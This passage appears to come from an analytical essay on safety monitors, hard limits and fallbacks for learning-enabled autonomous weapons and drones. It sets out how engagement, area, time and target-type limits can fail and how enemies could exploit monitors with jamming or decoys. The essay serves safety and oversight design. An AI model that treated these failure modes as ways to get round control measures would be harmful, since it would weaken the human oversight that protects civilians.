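λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup manoeuvre still works. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the jet stayed between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard against a 4 g limit. The system never commanded more than 4 g, but the jet responded with a slight delay and overshot by fractions of a g.

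The team counts all 14 tests as successes, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The case for the system therefore depends largely on its mathematics, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The flights also don't show how the monitor would handle a neural network, which might behave more erratically than a test pilot.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that had to keep a small satellite's sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds the network no longer met the pointing requirement. A separate program that predicted the network's performance had shown a decline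 from about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

The same program rated the situation as familiar throughout, so a monitor that looked only for unfamiliar inputs would have given no warning. This was a single test of a situation that developed slowly and resembled the simulations, so it provides little evidence about a drone encountering new camouflage. The team expects that if spacecraft ever train their own models in orbit, safety will depend heavily on monitors and limits, because people will have little chance to test each version first.

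### Hard limits outside the learning component

A weapon can't blend two commands about firing, so its monitor has to either allow or block each command to fire. Boulanin and colleagues include deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls on a weapon, along with limits on its targets and on where and for how long it can operate. If the learning component can change these limits, they don't protect people.

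In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divide a single computer into two isolated parts. One part runs the neural networks, and the other holds the safety monitor, the fallback controller, and the connections to sensors and motors. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and found that the fallback helped prevent faults the learning component would have caused.

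In a loitering drone, the protected part would store the area, the end time, the permitted target types and the maximum number of engagements. It would also control the only circuit that can release a weapon. The learning model could request an attack but couldn't rewrite the limits, whatever happened to its parameters.

The protected part also needs its own measurements. If the learning navigation model supplied the drone's position, an error in that model would shift the boundary too. The shot counter must keep its count through a restart, or a drone with a limit of three could fire three times, restart and fire three more.

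| Limit | What software compares | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engagements | Releases so far with the maximum | A restart clears the count, or each drone in a group has its own |
| Duration | A clock with the end time | The clock is wrong, as at Dhahran |
| Area | The target's position with a stored boundary | Jamming or false satellite signals corrupt the position |
| Target type | The recogniser's label with a list | The label is wrong |
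| No attacks on civilians | Nothing it can measure directly | A civilian's pickup and a soldier's can look identical |

A limit on the number of attacks is the most reliable because it needs no information from outside the weapon. But ten drones limited to three attacks each could make 30 in total, so a commander who wants no more than ten has to limit each drone to one.

Position checks get worse without satellite navigation. Suppose jamming leaves a drone with a position error that grows by up to 10 m a minute, and its approved area is 1 km square. After 20 minutes the error could be 200 m, so the software should allow attacks only on targets that appear at least 200 m inside the boundary. That leaves a square of 600 m by 600 m, or 36 per cent of the area. After 50 minutes nothing is left, and the drone has to hold fire. (This ignores any error in measuring where the target is relative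 to the drone, which would shrink the area further.)

A list of target types is a weaker limit because it depends on the weapon recognising targets correctly, but the place of use can strengthen it. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. The mine ignored surface ships, no civilian objects were nearby underwater, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. If its recognition failed, there was almost nothing else for it to hit. A drone using the same kind of list over a farming district could hit many wrong targets.

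When the target can move, a time limit also limits the area the weapon searches. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, searched everywhere its target could have sailed since launch. A ship at 30 knots can cover about 9 km in ten minutes. If the flight takes twice as long, the missile has to search four times the area, with more chances to find the wrong ship.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reports that a learned planner for air missions never entered closed airspace in 6,000 test missions but broke another constraint in 35 of them. Map boundaries are among the easier limits to enforce, but staying within them doesn't make a mission correct. A drone can stay inside its area, finish on time and fire only once, yet still hit an ambulance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026)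 found, in tests with faulty high-level commands, that keeping a vehicle safe was not enough to keep its mission correct.

### Choosing a fallback

Every available fallback is dangerous in some situation. A weapon that stops unnecessarily, for example, may leave people undefended, which is more serious than the few seconds an F-16 usually loses when it pulls up unnecessarily.

| Fallback | Works well when | Dangerous when |
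|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The weapon is on the attack and can wait | Missiles are arriving and nothing else can stop them |
| Return to base | Navigation works and the route is clear | Navigation is the faulty part, or the enemy can follow the drone to its crew |
| Hand control to an operator | The link works and the operator has time to understand the situation | The link is down or the decision is seconds away |
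| Revert to the last approved model | A recent update or learning in use caused the fault | The surroundings have changed |
| Self-deactivate | The weapon can switch off or come down in an empty place | It falls on a town, lies by a road with a live warhead, or exposes the troops it protects |

Missile defence is the clearest case against always stopping when nobody can review. If 12 missiles approach and the battery halts after three engagements, the other nine get through. A monitor that stops the system in unfamiliar situations could make this worse. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI suggests that a monitor might check whether the system is in a state that was rare or unknown during training. Mass attacks are rare by nature, so the defence might shut down when people needed it most. An enemy who learned of the rule could also trigger a shutdown with strange-looking decoys.

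A narrower fallback would be safer for such a battery. It could keep engaging objects that move faster than any aircraft can fly, and hold fire on everything slower until a person approves. The battery would still fire at a Scud moving at 2 km per second, but it would not have fired at the British Tornado in 2003 without approval. However, the rule would let some real anti-radiation missiles through. It also might not have saved the F/A-18, because a speed rule depends on radar data, and interference had probably created a false track of a ballistic missile.

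Handing control to a person is often less cautious than it sounds. The F-16 instructor saw the whole dive, understood it at once and still couldn't stop it. Flight tests can give the person better support. The neural-network autopilot in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) has a filter on its commands, a separate envelope monitor and a safety pilot ready to take over. Ancel (2024) describes drone tests in which a monitor ran independently of the autopilot and either the software or a pilot could start the contingency manoeuvre. An operator supervising several drones who is suddenly given control of one eight seconds before impact is in a much weaker position. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense therefore tells testers to check a human fallback for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

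CNAS argues against requiring that people always be able to deactivate a weapon. Its example is a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, so a commander might choose unguided bombs instead, which could harm more civilians. This argument works well for munitions that fly for seconds over a small area that somebody has just chosen. It is much weaker for a drone that searches for two hours, and it does not apply to limits that people set before launch.

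Fallbacks can also run in sequence. A drone that loses its link might hold fire and try to reconnect for two minutes, then fly home by a fixed route. If it lacked the fuel to return, it would land in a field the commander had chosen and disarm itself. But if drones always fly home when they lose the link, an enemy with a good jammer can drive them all away. A commander who can't accept that might authorise the drone to finish an attack that an operator confirmed shortly before the link failed. This fits the US requirement that a weapon end an engagement or seek new orders if it can't finish in the intended time.

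Sometimes two limits conflict. Hobbs and colleagues, in the 2021 tutorial, describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a boundary. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground but cross the boundary. Similarly, an armed drone's shortest route home may pass over a town. Somebody has to rank the limits beforehand, since nobody can review the choice when the conflict arises.

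Operators will switch off a fallback that triggers too easily. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They aimed for it to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible, and they gave pilots an off switch. An off switch is harder to justify for weapons because a weapon's limits mostly protect other people, whereas Auto GCAS mainly protects the pilot who might turn it off. A crew therefore shouldn't be able to remove a weapon's limits alone.

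### Why an old model may not help

Restoring an old model restores its parameters but not the conditions it was tested in. At the ammunition depot, the gun's parameters had never changed, so reloading the approved version would not have stopped it from firing at the next cargo drone.

The same thing can happen after a real update. Suppose version 14 of a drone's recogniser mislabelled 1 per cent of tractors as tanks in its tests. Farmers then start welding cages over their tractors to protect themselves from drones. Version 15 mislabels 20 per cent of the caged tractors, so the unit goes back to version 14, which mislabels 15 per cent of them. Among 200 caged tractors, the change reduces wrong labels from 40 to 30, but a commander who trusts version 14's test report would expect only 2.

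Automatic restoration is more useful against sabotage. In Nesti and colleagues' computer, the software that separates the two parts can detect abnormal behaviour in one part, shut that part down and load a trusted copy. This removes malicious code but does not help with a caged tractor.

Restarting can help if the fault builds up inside the system, as Patriot's clock error did. But that error began to grow again after every restart, so restarting only delayed the problem by hours.

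### From a halt to a return to service

CNAS proposes that commanders act on any evidence that an autonomous weapon is not performing as expected, and that somebody investigate every unintended engagement against noncombatants. It doesn't explain how a weapon returns to service. A workable sequence has six steps.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone restarts the weapon, the crew copies its parameters, stored experience, settings, sensor recordings and shot log, and notes any clock error. A restart may erase whatever the weapon learned that day. If the crew needs the gun back within a minute, it should at least have an automatic copy from before the last shot.
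2. **Check identical systems.** Other weapons with the same model may be about to make the same mistake. Those in similar surroundings should stop or switch to a narrower mode at once. Weapons that learn in use need individual checks, because copies diverge.
3. **Find the cause.** CNAS lists design faults, inadequate testing, operator error, poor training, bad intelligence, misidentification, malfunction and enemy action such as hacking. Investigators can narrow this down by replaying the recorded inputs through the saved model and through the last approved one.
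4. **Correct it.** The remedy need not involve the model. At the depot, the quickest might be to load the cargo drones' identification codes or send them by another route.
5. **Retest.** The tests should include the incident itself, the usual regression tests and the fallback. The Department of Defense's guidebook wants testers to verify that a system switches to its alternative, and back, reliably and in time.
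6. **Approve the return.** A named person signs for the exact version, the limits and the places where the weapon may operate.

The replay in step 3 can give three main results:

| Saved model | Last approved model | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the mistake | Gets it right | The update or learning in use | Restore the approved model |
| Repeats the mistake | Makes it too | Changed surroundings, a bad sensor or a gap in both models | Restrict the weapon's use, then correct and retrain |
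| Gets it right | Either result | Settings, timing or a reaction to other systems | Examine everything around the model |

The third row needs care because a replay can't reproduce a group of drones reacting to each other's reports, and a model may score an object slightly differently on a laboratory computer than on the drone's own chip. If investigators can't reproduce a mistake, it may still happen again.

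Neither the commander waiting for the weapon nor the engineer who corrected it should approve its return. During an attack, though, a commander may need a halted air defence battery before the investigation ends. The approving authority could let the battery return in a narrower mode until a set time, when it goes back to holding fire.

The approval also has to state which mode the weapon will be in. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 was still in automatic mode when an operator took it off standby.
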